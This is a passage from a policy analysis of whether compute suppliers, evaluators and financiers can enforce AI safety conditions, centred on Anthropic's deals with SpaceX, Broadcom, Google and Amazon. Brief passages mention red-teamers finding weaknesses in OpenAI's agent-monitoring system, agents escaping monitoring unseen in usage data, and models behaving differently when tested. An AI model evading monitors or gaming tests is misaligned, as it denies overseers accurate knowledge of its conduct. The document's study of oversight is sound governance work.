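The two companies have since expanded the deal several times. By September 2026 it was worth up to $84.5 billion, and Anthropic's October prospectus put it at up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. According to the passage quoted in Hindustan Times, Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic anticipated for December 2026. That is about two and a half times the full monthly price agreed in May.

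The prospectus also has clearer rules on cancellation. Neither side can cancel during initial periods that end in January and March 2027. After that, either can cancel the relevant agreement on 90 days' notice. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), the agreements could therefore end around late April and late June 2027 at the earliest.

SpaceX does not appear to have used its right to reclaim the compute. Infobae found no report of a cancellation notice by mid-November, and Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November kept the same terms. The lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence, because SpaceX is now a listed company and, Cape Fear Advisors argues, would have to disclose the end of such an important contract promptly.

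Musk has also not said what would count as harming humanity. His later remarks mostly make a sudden withdrawal less likely. Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026) reports that in July, when someone on X suggested that he could kill Anthropic by cutting off its compute, Musk replied that he would never do so "in a way that hurt them badly", even though the two companies compete. In November, an unconfirmed summary of an Anthropic meeting with analysts circulated online, suggesting that the deal would end by mid-2027. Musk answered that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. A week later, he told a conference that Anthropic was "extremely likely" to keep renting and might want another ten gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. Anthropic has not announced such an order.

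The threat may have been tested at least once. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's prospectus cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of the unintended results autonomous AI can have. SpaceX took no public action over them and expanded the deal. Musk may have thought, reasonably, that the incidents fell well short of harming humanity, or he may have been unwilling to lose the revenue. The standard is so vague that outsiders cannot tell which, and Anthropic may not know either.

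### Anthropic's side of the inequality

Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a note for investors from the research firm PitchBook, estimated that if SpaceX withdrew, an emergency migration would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, engineering work and slower service. This range is only illustrative, because Rolfes does not explain it and the note dates from June, when the agreed full price was still $1.25 billion a month. If the migration cost rose in line with the monthly price, the midpoint would now be about $10 billion.

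The true loss could be higher. At full delivery, Anthropic will pay SpaceX about two thirds more each month than it spent on all its compute in the second quarter of 2026. Musk said in October that SpaceX had looked for spare capacity elsewhere and found none of any type, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight*. Anthropic would be searching in the same market. But it probably would not have to turn customers away at once. Tom's Hardware found that less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. The company could therefore protect them for a while by cutting research and training, though this would make its later models worse.

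The investor Gene Munster told Roytburg in May that the deal had an 80% chance of surviving for two years, and he attributed the other 20% mainly to Musk's habit of changing his mind. His forecast is a rough guide to the chance that a developer loses compute despite complying, but it is one person's guess and predates both the expansion of the deal and Musk's reassurances.

Suppose that losing SpaceX's compute would cost Anthropic $10 billion, and that the risk of losing it is 20% if Anthropic complies and 30% if it commits a breach. The threat would then deter breaches worth up to $1 billion, or about eight days of Anthropic's revenue at its second-quarter pace. If delaying a model by a month cost Anthropic a tenth of that month's sales, or about $0.4 billion, it would accept the delay to satisfy SpaceX. But if a breach raised the risk only to 22%, the threat would deter only breaches worth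 up to $0.2 billion, and Anthropic would release the model. Nobody outside the two companies could say whether 30% or 22% is closer to the true risk, and quite possibly nobody inside them could either.

The harm to Anthropic from losing SpaceX's capacity should also change during 2027. Anthropic has arranged up to two gigawatts of AMD chips, half of them due in the first half of the year, and about 0.4 gigawatts from the data centre company TeraWulf from late in the year, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If this capacity can replace SpaceX's, the threat will be much weaker just as SpaceX becomes free to leave. But if Anthropic's demand grows as fast as Musk suggests, it will need the new chips as well as the old ones and have no spare capacity if SpaceX leaves.

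### SpaceX's side

Carrying out the threat in May would have hurt SpaceX, which had idle chips and a share sale to complete. Fortune (2026) calculated in July that SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google could together bring in about $26 billion a year, more than the whole company earned in 2025.

Anthropic has become even more important to SpaceX since then. It reportedly provided about $5 billion of SpaceX's $14.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At the full price, it would pay $9.3 billion a quarter, which would be about half of SpaceX's revenue if the rest stayed the same.

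Even so, SpaceX might be able to replace Anthropic. Musk said in October that SpaceX could rent out its compute "several times over", and that even old chips were fetching more than when they were new. If SpaceX cut off Anthropic and the chips sat idle for two months, it would lose $6.2 billion in rent. If the next customers paid 10% more, it would need 20 months to make that back. But with 90 days' notice, it could find those customers in advance and might lose almost nothing.

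This makes an orderly exit much more credible than a sudden one. But an orderly exit hurts Anthropic less, because it gives Anthropic three months to find other chips and move its work. SpaceX therefore probably can't make a threat that is both credible and devastating.

The chip shortage also makes SpaceX more willing to withdraw after a breach, because other customers are waiting. But those customers are waiting even if Anthropic complies, and if their higher bids tempt SpaceX to end the agreement anyway, withdrawal despite compliance becomes more likely too. Musk gave this kind of reason for wanting a short lease. A tight market therefore increases Anthropic's loss and makes SpaceX's threat more believable, but does not necessarily give Anthropic a stronger reason to be careful.

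SpaceX, however, has a reputation as a supplier to protect. Musk compared renting compute to launching satellites for SpaceX's competitors on fair terms. Google also rents chips from SpaceX, and if SpaceX cut off Anthropic for a reason that looked like a pretext, any large customer might demand a discount or a longer guaranteed term. This risk discourages arbitrary withdrawal, which helps deterrence, but it may also discourage SpaceX from acting on a real breach that it could not prove.

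The inequality also applies to SpaceX's conduct, because Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice too from early 2027. If SpaceX provided poor service or threatened to withdraw the compute unless Anthropic paid more, it would risk losing its largest customer. That risk matters less while other customers are waiting for compute, but it would matter a great deal if the shortage ended.

### Can a vague clause discipline a developer?

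There is a good argument that vague conditions help, because a developer that does not know exactly what would breach them has a reason to avoid anything that comes close. If a contract demands exactly 30 days of testing, the developer will test for 30 days and stop, even if it finds something worrying on the last day. It can also exploit anything the contract omits, and nobody can list in advance all the ways a new kind of AI might do damage.

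The inequality can accommodate this. Suppose the loss from withdrawal is $10 billion, and each extra week of testing lowers the chance of withdrawal by one percentage point. A week of testing is then worth $100 million to the developer. If a week costs $50 million, the developer will keep testing until another week would lower the chance by less than half a percentage point. This happens without any breach or withdrawal, so Musk's statement may have had an effect even though SpaceX has not acted. *Anthropic's compute week*, in the newsletter sensemaker, argues that it hardly matters whether SpaceX ever uses the right, because compute that depends on a supplier's judgement of the developer's AI becomes something like a licence. The newsletter assumes that the right is in the contract, which nobody has established, but a developer could reasonably worry about it either way.

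The threat of withdrawal gives a developer a reason to do extra testing only if the testing makes withdrawal less likely, and with a vague clause it may not. SpaceX's decision could depend on how much Musk likes Anthropic that month, whether SpaceX needs the chips, and how well its own model, Grok, is doing against Claude. Another week of testing affects none of these. If a few friendly meetings would reduce the risk with less effort, a sensible developer would hold the meetings instead. Musk's change of heart in May suggests this is a realistic worry. He went from calling Anthropic evil to renting it a data centre after a week of conversations, and he has not published any standard that Anthropic had to meet.

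The reply seems stronger in this case. Musk's statement probably gives Anthropic some extra reason to avoid a spectacular disaster, since almost any supplier would want to distance itself from one. But such a disaster would also bring lawsuits, lost customers and government intervention, so the extra reason is small. A condition could add the most incentive in ordinary decisions, such as whether to test for another month, but Anthropic has little basis for guessing how Musk would react to those.

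Writing the same words into the contract would not help much either. Until early 2027, a harm clause would give SpaceX a way out that it otherwise lacks. After that, SpaceX can leave without giving a reason, and the clause would matter only if it allowed SpaceX to act in less than 90 days. A narrower promise would probably do more for safety. SpaceX could commit to keep supplying Anthropic as long as Anthropic passed certain tests, and to suspend part of the service if it failed them. This would lower the risk Anthropic faces when it complies and raise the risk when it does not. But SpaceX would have to give up some of its freedom to take the chips back, and Musk asked for a short lease to keep that freedom.

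## Who can tell whether a safety condition has been broken?

The hypothetical supplier in the earlier example had a 75% chance of finding out about a breach and an 80% chance of then judging it correctly. Those numbers are too high for most safety conditions, because a supplier sees little of what a developer does with the chips it supplies.

### What a cloud provider can see

Cloud providers normally promise not to read their customers' code and data, but they still learn a fair amount from running the machines. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) studied how much in *Governing Through the Cloud*, interviewing six providers and examining several privacy policies.

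A provider knows at least who its customer claims to be. It collects names, payment details, tax numbers and login locations. A determined customer can fake much of this, though anyone who wants a hundred thousand chips will find it hard to stay anonymous.

The provider also knows how much compute it has supplied, because it bills by the chip and the hour. It can estimate the number of operations, meaning single additions or multiplications, that a customer has carried out:

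operations ≈ number of chips × top speed of each chip × time × share of that speed achieved in practice

Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and 90 days. At that rate, 220,000 such chips, roughly the number in the data centre Anthropic rents from SpaceX, would need about 25 days. A customer can hardly falsify the bill for the chips, but an estimate of computing based on that bill is only an upper limit for any one model, since the customer may have run many smaller jobs or left chips idle.

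The pattern of activity gives some idea of what kind of job is running. Training a large model keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, and they constantly exchange results with one another but send little to the internet. Serving customers produces much more outside traffic. Researchers have trained software to use such patterns to tell ten types of AI model apart, with 95% accuracy. But they had mostly run the jobs themselves, and real ones would be messier. Heim and colleagues say that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

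Newer training methods make the pattern even less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts huge numbers of tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. A chip does much the same work to produce those attempts as it does to answer customers' questions, so a provider could mistake an important stage of training for ordinary use.

### Turning providers into inspectors

Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for cloud providers:

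- Securer. The provider protects the buildings, machines and network so that nobody steals a model. The paper considers current protection good enough against opportunistic criminals but not against the best state-backed hackers.
- Record keeper. The provider stores information about who used how much compute, which helps investigators after an accident.
- Verifier. The provider checks what customers tell it. If a developer says that it trained several small models and not one large one, the provider looks at whether the usage fits.
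- Enforcer. The provider slows, limits or cuts off service to a customer that breaks the rules.

Providers already do much of the first two for commercial reasons. The other two would require them to inspect their own customers. Providers need not wait for a government to act. The paper suggests they could write safety rules for AI development into their terms of service, which now largely lack them.

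Egan and Heim (2023) made an earlier proposal in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government to make compute providers run checks, like those banks must run on their clients, on anyone who uses more than a certain number of operations. Providers would verify these customers' identities, watch for fraud, keep records and report customers that matched a high-risk profile. The government could then tell providers to refuse them service. Providers can switch off rented compute at any time, unlike a chip that has already gone abroad.

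The US took up part of this idea. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10^26 operations. The department proposed rules in January 2024, including identity checks on foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department does not appear to have issued a final rule by late 2026. It could still finalize the rule on identity checks, because that rule also rests on an order Trump signed in 2021.

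Even if the rule had been finalized, it would have done little about OpenAI or Anthropic, because it covered only foreign customers. Biden's order required American developers to report their own large training runs and safety test results, but Heim and colleagues noted that the order provided no way to verify those reports. A know-your-customer scheme is also most useful for finding unknown developers, and Amazon already knows who Anthropic is.

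### What usage data leaves out

A cloud provider cannot tell from usage data whether a developer tested its model for dangerous abilities, because a safety test looks like any other use of the model. Heim and colleagues concluded that providers could not check for such tests without seeing the developer's code and data.

Confidential computing might eventually solve this. Some chips have a sealed area that can run a program and issue a signed statement about it while keeping everything else secret. A developer could use this to prove that it ran an agreed test on a particular model and got a certain score. In 2024 the technique was still unproven for this purpose. It would not show that the test was a good one, and some models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

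Usage data also does not show whether safeguards work. Somebody has to attack them to find out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI's cloud providers could hardly have noticed these weaknesses, because an agent that escapes monitoring uses much the same chips, in much the same way, as one that does not.

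Providers know least about how developers use their models internally. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The company had analysed more than 30,000 simultaneous agents on its internal platform. It also reported that 6% of its research and development compute went to safety work during one week in July. If a provider required 10%, it could not check whether the developer had complied, because safety research and other research both appear on the bill as chip-hours.

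Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to check how developers use their compute. Developers would log every job, separate work that makes models more capable from work that does not, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. Dean and Larsen admit that a developer could cheat the basic version by mislabelling research or running it on computers outside the log, but they argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough to confirm a large shift away from capability research, but not to check a safety budget of only 6%.

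### Why compute thresholds miss models

Many proposed rules apply only above a certain amount of compute. This spares small customers, and it made sense when the most capable models were reliably those that took the most compute to train.

A developer could avoid a compute threshold by splitting a training run between providers. It could train a model for 45 days with one provider, then finish it with another. If the whole run took 10^26 operations, each provider would count only half of them. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers also record how fast a customer is computing. A provider could then notice a cluster fast enough to pass the threshold in 90 days, even if the customer leaves after 45. But this would also flag customers with large, short jobs, and the providers would have to share records to connect the two halves of a split run. Because the providers are competitors, Egan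 and Heim asked the government to explain what antitrust law lets them share.

A developer may split its work among compute providers without trying to evade safety conditions. Anthropic rents compute from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX for ordinary commercial reasons, and none of them sees all its usage.

A developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider monitoring it. Both proposals would consider extending the duties to companies' own compute, but the company would then be monitoring itself. Anthropic is moving some way towards using its own compute with its Anthropic Direct programme. The firms that run the programme's data centres may see less than a full cloud provider does, though even electricity use gives a rough idea of how hard the chips are working.

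More efficient algorithms are a bigger problem, because they weaken a compute threshold even when everyone reports honestly. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these models set new performance records. Kaplan said algorithms had improved so quickly that training compute had become a poor guide to what a model can do.

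*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a fuller Chinese account, adds that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use that threshold to define the models they cover. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25. Heim and colleagues calculate that 6,000 H100s could reach 10^25 operations in 90 days. The lower threshold would therefore cover many more companies, including some that pose little risk, and lawmakers would have to lower it again if algorithms kept improving.

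Compute use still helps identify serious developers. Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, generating training data and the final training run. A customer's total bill is therefore better evidence about the company than about any one of its models.

The measures that might replace compute are harder for a supplier to check. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objected that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities against 149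 for o3 (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

Kaplan would instead combine a capability score with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This is probably a better guide to danger, but every part of it requires access to the developer's models or staff. A supplier can count chip-hours by itself, but for these measures it would have to trust the developer or an inspector.

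### Four possible judges

Unless the contract says otherwise, the supplier will usually be the first to judge whether a condition has been broken, since it controls the service. It mostly sees only usage data, although some partnerships studied by the FTC let providers see more. Google and Amazon know how to test an advanced model because they build their own, but a company that only rents out chips may not.

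SpaceX has conflicting interests in judging whether Anthropic has broken a condition. It depends heavily on Anthropic's rent, which gives it a reason to overlook a breach. But IBTimes UK reports that SpaceX was also training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus II, one of the sites where it supplies Anthropic. As a competitor, it has a reason to find a breach. Heim and colleagues worry more about leniency, because a provider and a developer with close financial ties both profit from rapid progress and so may collude on false reports. The paper recommends extra outside scrutiny in such cases, and protection for whistleblowers.

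The developer has by far the best access and usually the most expertise, but it would be judging itself. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, and outside reviewers have found serious faults in them. METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the section relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

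METR later spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This doesn't show that Anthropic was dishonest, and the company did invite METR in. But a supplier that relied on the public report would have underestimated the acceleration.

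An outside evaluator can have much of the developer's own access without owning shares in the company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Six people received company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and model design remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

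METR takes donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies let it use their models for free. It still has a conflict of interest, because the developer chooses its evaluator and can presumably stop inviting it. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

METR said of its 11-week study that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A supplier that cut off service based on redacted evidence would have to defend the decision without seeing all of the evidence.

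Six people may also be too few. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that big banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of experience with them. Bank examiners also have legal authority, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

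A public authority can force a company to hand over evidence, as the FTC did with the cloud partnerships. Expertise is harder for it to acquire, and Egan and Heim wanted the Commerce Department to build it up. Heim and colleagues saw an advantage in having one department both promote the industry and manage its risks, but such a department might be reluctant to rule against a national champion.

The US federal government has mostly left others to judge whether a safety condition has been broken. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. California goes further with SB 53, which requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model and lets the state's attorney general seek fines. But the reporting duty applies only to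 models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so by Kaplan's account it may not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026.

### Testing two conditions

The table covers two conditions for each judge. One is vague, like Musk's statement about AI that harms humanity. The other requires the developer to publish a safety test report before releasing a model.

| Judge | Did the developer's AI "harm humanity"? | Did the developer publish a test report before release? |
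|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Has to invent a standard, and gains or loses money from the answer | Easy to check from the developer's website |
| Developer | Knows the most but is unlikely to rule against itself | Knows the answer, and others can easily catch a lie |
| Outside evaluator | Can investigate what the AI did, but has no special authority on what counts as harming humanity | Easy to check, and can also assess the tests |
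| Public authority | A court could hear evidence and interpret the phrase, probably long after the harm | Easy to check, and could punish a false report if the law allows |

Better access does not make a vague condition clear. If a criminal used Claude to shut down a hospital's computers for a day, everyone might agree on the facts and still disagree about whether Anthropic's AI had harmed humanity. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) discusses a different kind of limit, but its test is useful here. Under that test, reasonable experts should largely agree on how a definition applies to a given case.

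The report condition passes that test easily, but a developer could satisfy it with a bad report. An evaluator can judge a report's quality, but not quickly. On 20 October and 5 November, METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report. A supplier that wanted such a review before release would have to make the developer wait, and the developer would resist because delay is expensive.

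Another problem is that a condition on release does not cover a model the developer uses only internally. In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on its capability index, against 179.4 for the best model it had released, according to 机器之心. Anthropic was already using the stronger model internally. A better condition would require the developer to publish the results of named tests, with an evaluator's opinion of them, before it releases a model or uses it for its own research. The supplier could check these documents without seeing any code, but it would need the evaluator to confirm when internal use began.

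A condition this clear could strengthen the supplier's threat. In the earlier example, the supplier had a 50% chance of acting once it had found a breach and judged it correctly. If a missing report made it certain that the supplier would do both, the probability of withdrawal after a breach would rise from 30% to 50%, and the threat would deter breaches worth up to $1.92 billion instead of $1.12 billion. But a supplier may be less willing to end a huge contract over a missing document than over a disaster. If its chance of acting fell to 30%, the advantage would disappear. Suspending a small part of the service until the report appears would be a more believable penalty.

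## Do conditions attached to money change what developers do?

An investor could demand the same test report that a cloud provider could, and withhold money until the developer published it. Investors cannot monitor the chips, but they often see accounts, plans and board papers. They have also written conditions into contracts for decades, so the evidence on whether conditions work is much better for money than for compute.

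### How financiers bind a company

Financiers have several tools:

- Staged money. The financier promises a total but pays it in parts, or tranches, each of which depends on a milestone such as a sales figure or a working product.
- Covenants. The borrower promises, for example, to keep its debts below some multiple of its earnings. A breach usually lets the lender demand the whole loan back at once, even if the borrower has never missed a payment.
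- Board seats and vetoes. A director reads internal papers and votes on big decisions. An investor with a veto can block some of them, such as a sale of the company, without holding a majority.
- Penalty interest. The borrower pays a higher rate after a breach.
- Refusing the next round. This needs no contract. A company that spends more than it earns will need money again, and new investors get nervous when the old ones decline to take part.

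Unlike access to compute, money can't be cut off once it has been paid. Suppose an investor buys $5 billion of a developer's shares now and promises to buy another $5 billion next year. If the developer breaks a safety condition in between, it keeps the first $5 billion and has probably spent some of it on chips. The investor can threaten to withhold only the second payment.

A lender is better placed to enforce conditions because it can demand repayment. But a borrower that cannot repay may go bankrupt and leave the lender with a fraction of its money, so lenders mostly threaten to demand repayment in order to renegotiate. Charging penalty interest is much milder than cutting off servers, and the threat is more believable because the lender gains by carrying it out. An investor with a veto can stop a dangerous release before it happens if the contract covers releases and the investor hears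 about the plan in time.

Money is also easier to replace than compute. If an investor withholds the second $5 billion, the developer still has the shares it would have handed over. If it can sell them to somebody else for 4% less, the investor's refusal costs it $200 million. In a chip shortage, a developer may find no replacement compute at any price.

### What lenders do after a breach

The best evidence comes from ordinary bank loans. Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, studied American companies that had promised their lenders to keep a minimum net worth or a minimum ratio of short-term assets to short-term debts. Companies just below the minimum are usually similar to those just above it, except that their lenders can demand repayment. Comparing the two groups, a method called regression discontinuity, therefore isolates the effect of the breach.

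Chava and Roberts found that breaching a loan condition reduced a company's investment by about 1% of its capital per quarter, or 13% below its earlier level. The cuts came mainly at companies whose lenders knew less about them or had more reason to worry about their managers' incentives.

Greg Nini, David Smith and Amir Sufi read 3,720 loan agreements for *Creditor Control Rights and Firm Investment Policy* (2009) and found that 32% directly limited the borrower's spending on buildings and equipment. Lenders were more likely to add such a limit when the borrower's credit worsened, and borrowers then invested less. Their later paper, *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (2012), covered the filings of US non-financial companies from 1996 to 2008. In any given year, 10% to 20% of them reported breaching a loan agreement. These companies then made fewer acquisitions,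 invested less, reduced their debts and replaced their chief executives more often. Their operating results and share prices also improved, though some struggling companies would have recovered anyway.

So financial covenants change borrowers' behaviour long before bankruptcy. The way they work is encouraging for safety conditions, because the borrower's accounts show fairly clearly whether it has breached the covenant, and the lender can then ask for something much smaller than full repayment. A covenant that required an evaluator's report before each release could work similarly, since a missing report is as easy to spot as a low net worth.

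The effect is probably not the same size for AI developers. Lenders enforce financial covenants to get their money back, but a developer that skips its safety tests may be more likely to repay, at least for a while, so lenders may have less reason to enforce safety conditions. The companies in these studies also often had little cash and few other lenders. A developer with plenty of both could repay the loan instead of complying.

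Lenders' usual remedy might even make things worse. A developer that has to cut spending might train fewer models, but it might cut safety research first because that research brings in little revenue.

### Venture contracts and success

Venture capitalists use a wider range of conditions. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg (2003), in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, analysed 213 investments by 14 venture capital firms in 119 young companies. The contracts set rights to profits, votes, board seats and the proceeds of a sale separately, and often made them depend on performance. Some used milestones other than sales, such as regulatory approval for a drug. An investor in AI could therefore make an instalment of funding depend on a safety result without a new kind of contract. But a regulator decides whether a drug is approved, whereas AI investors would have to find someone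 to judge the safety result.

Kaplan and Strömberg also found that investors typically took full control if a company did badly, and gave up most of their control rights if it did very well. This makes sense for an investor worried about losing money, but safety requires nearly the opposite. An AI developer does very well when its models become much more capable, which is also when those models can do the most damage.

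The study describes contracts and does not measure whether they changed what companies did. *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, 2016) comes closer to measuring an effect. When new airline routes made it quicker for venture capitalists to visit companies they had already funded, those companies produced more innovation and were more likely to be sold or listed successfully. Investors' attention therefore seems to matter, but these investors were focused on commercial success.

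### Loans that reward good behaviour

Sustainability-linked loans are the closest equivalent in ordinary finance to a safety condition. The borrower pays slightly less interest if it meets environmental or social targets, and slightly more if it misses them. Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found in *ESG Lending* that lending with environmental or social terms grew from $6 billion in 2016 to $322 billion in 2021, mostly through loans of this type. They also found that American borrowers that disclosed little about the terms tended to have worse environmental and social ratings after the loan than before it, while those that disclosed more did not show the same decline.

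Du, Harford and Shin, in *Who Benefits from Sustainability-Linked Loans?*, found no improvement in borrowers' ratings after such loans either. Both results are weaker than the covenant evidence, because companies choose whether to take these loans and the ratings are noisy. But if the loans had large benefits, researchers would probably have found them by now.

One likely reason is that the sums are small. The interest rate often moves by only about 0.05 percentage points, or $500,000 a year on a $1 billion loan, which is too little to make a large company rebuild a factory. The borrower also helps choose the targets and can pick ones it expects to meet anyway.

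Safety-linked loans to AI developers would face both problems. A lender can solve the first by charging more, but the second is harder to solve because the developer knows far better than the lender which tests its next model will pass.

### Anthropic's loans from its chip supplier

Anthropic's financing contracts contain much larger penalties. Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, as rent. Rijo explains that Anthropic receives no cash for the notes and adds the interest to its debt each quarter instead of paying it. The rate is 9% on notes issued in normal conditions and 13% on notes issued during a contractual "Breach Period". Over five years, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one.

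The extra four percentage points are 80 times the typical adjustment on a sustainability-linked loan, and come to $400 million a year on $10 billion of notes. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that pace, losing a tenth of a month's sales to a delay, as in the SpaceX example, would cost about $570 million. A year of penalty interest on $10 billion would therefore not quite be enough to make Anthropic wait. On the full $42 billion, the penalty would be about $1.7 billion a year, which is easily enough.

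Broadcom also has a harsher remedy. Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* reports that certain payment or performance defaults could make a large part of the lease payments due at once, while limiting Anthropic's ability to borrow through the notes to pay them. Anthropic has also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit.

This contract combines a threat over money with a threat over compute, and shows that a supplier can get a developer to accept severe penalties. But neither account of it mentions a penalty for unsafe conduct. Broadcom might also hesitate to use its harshest remedy because it expects Anthropic to be its largest compute customer in 2027.

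Outside lenders have less influence than the covenant studies might suggest. Anthropic resisted giving some of them the detailed financial information that borrowers normally provide, according to Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say*. As a result, some lenders declined to take part in the financing, which covered $4.6 billion of debt that Broadcom had not guaranteed. A lender that cannot get a developer's accounts would presumably also struggle to get its safety test results.

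A guarantor can ask a developer for more before it signs than afterwards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would pay 4.75–5% interest on the $31 billion of debt that Broadcom backed, and 8.75–9% on the rest. If Anthropic would otherwise have paid the higher rate on all of it, the guarantee saves it about $1.2 billion a year, so Broadcom could have asked for a good deal of safety testing in return. Once it has signed, Broadcom has much less leverage, because the lenders are relying on its promise. It also has no regular payment to withhold, since it pays only if Anthropic defaults, as Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* explains.

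### What Google and Amazon pay for

Google and Amazon have promised Anthropic money in stages, on conditions that reward growth. Google's $30 billion depends on revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the public version of the contract. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments, each linked to a milestone for computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*.

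A revenue target attached to an investment could discourage caution. Suppose, hypothetically, that Anthropic needs $100 billion of annual revenue to receive $10 billion from Google, and that delaying a model for more testing would leave it at $98 billion. The delay would cost Anthropic $2 billion in sales. It would also lose Google's $10 billion, but it could sell the same shares to other investors. If they paid 5% less, missing the target would add $500 million to the cost of the delay. That 25% increase would be unwelcome, but it probably wouldn't change Anthropic's decision. A developer with no other investors would be under far more pressure to release the model on time.

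Amazon and Google have little formal say over how Anthropic behaves. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, put Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4% when the shares began trading in November. According to Anthropic's prospectus, these shares carry no votes, but they generally gain them when the holder sells to an unrelated buyer. Amazon also has no board seat or board observer.

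Amazon's ownership of Anthropic also has a 12% ceiling, which limits how many of its convertible notes (loans it can swap for shares) it may convert. Amazon owns 14.6% of the shares already issued, but its stake is within the ceiling, at roughly 11%, when the shares that Anthropic may still have to issue are counted. The ceiling is a weak protection for Anthropic because Amazon can waive it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

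Amazon would be foolish to demand repayment of its Anthropic convertible notes over a safety breach. In October it held about $6.2 billion of them. At the price in Anthropic's share sale, the shares it could still get by converting them were worth roughly $128 billion. When a borrower becomes this successful, the right to demand repayment gives the lender little leverage, and the lender's interests become more like a shareholder's.

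That still gives Amazon and Google a reason to want some caution. Their Anthropic shares were worth about $308 billion at the offer price, so a scandal that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost them about $31 billion. But the share price reflects only harm that comes back to Anthropic through fines, lawsuits or lost customers. If a model did $500 billion of damage to other people and courts made Anthropic pay for a tenth of it, investors would have far too little reason to prevent that damage.

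### The conditions on OpenAI's money

In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, which was controlled by a nonprofit. The total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure into a more conventional company by the end of the year. In *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap*, Weber and Renbarger (2025) described the unfinished restructuring as a real threat to OpenAI.

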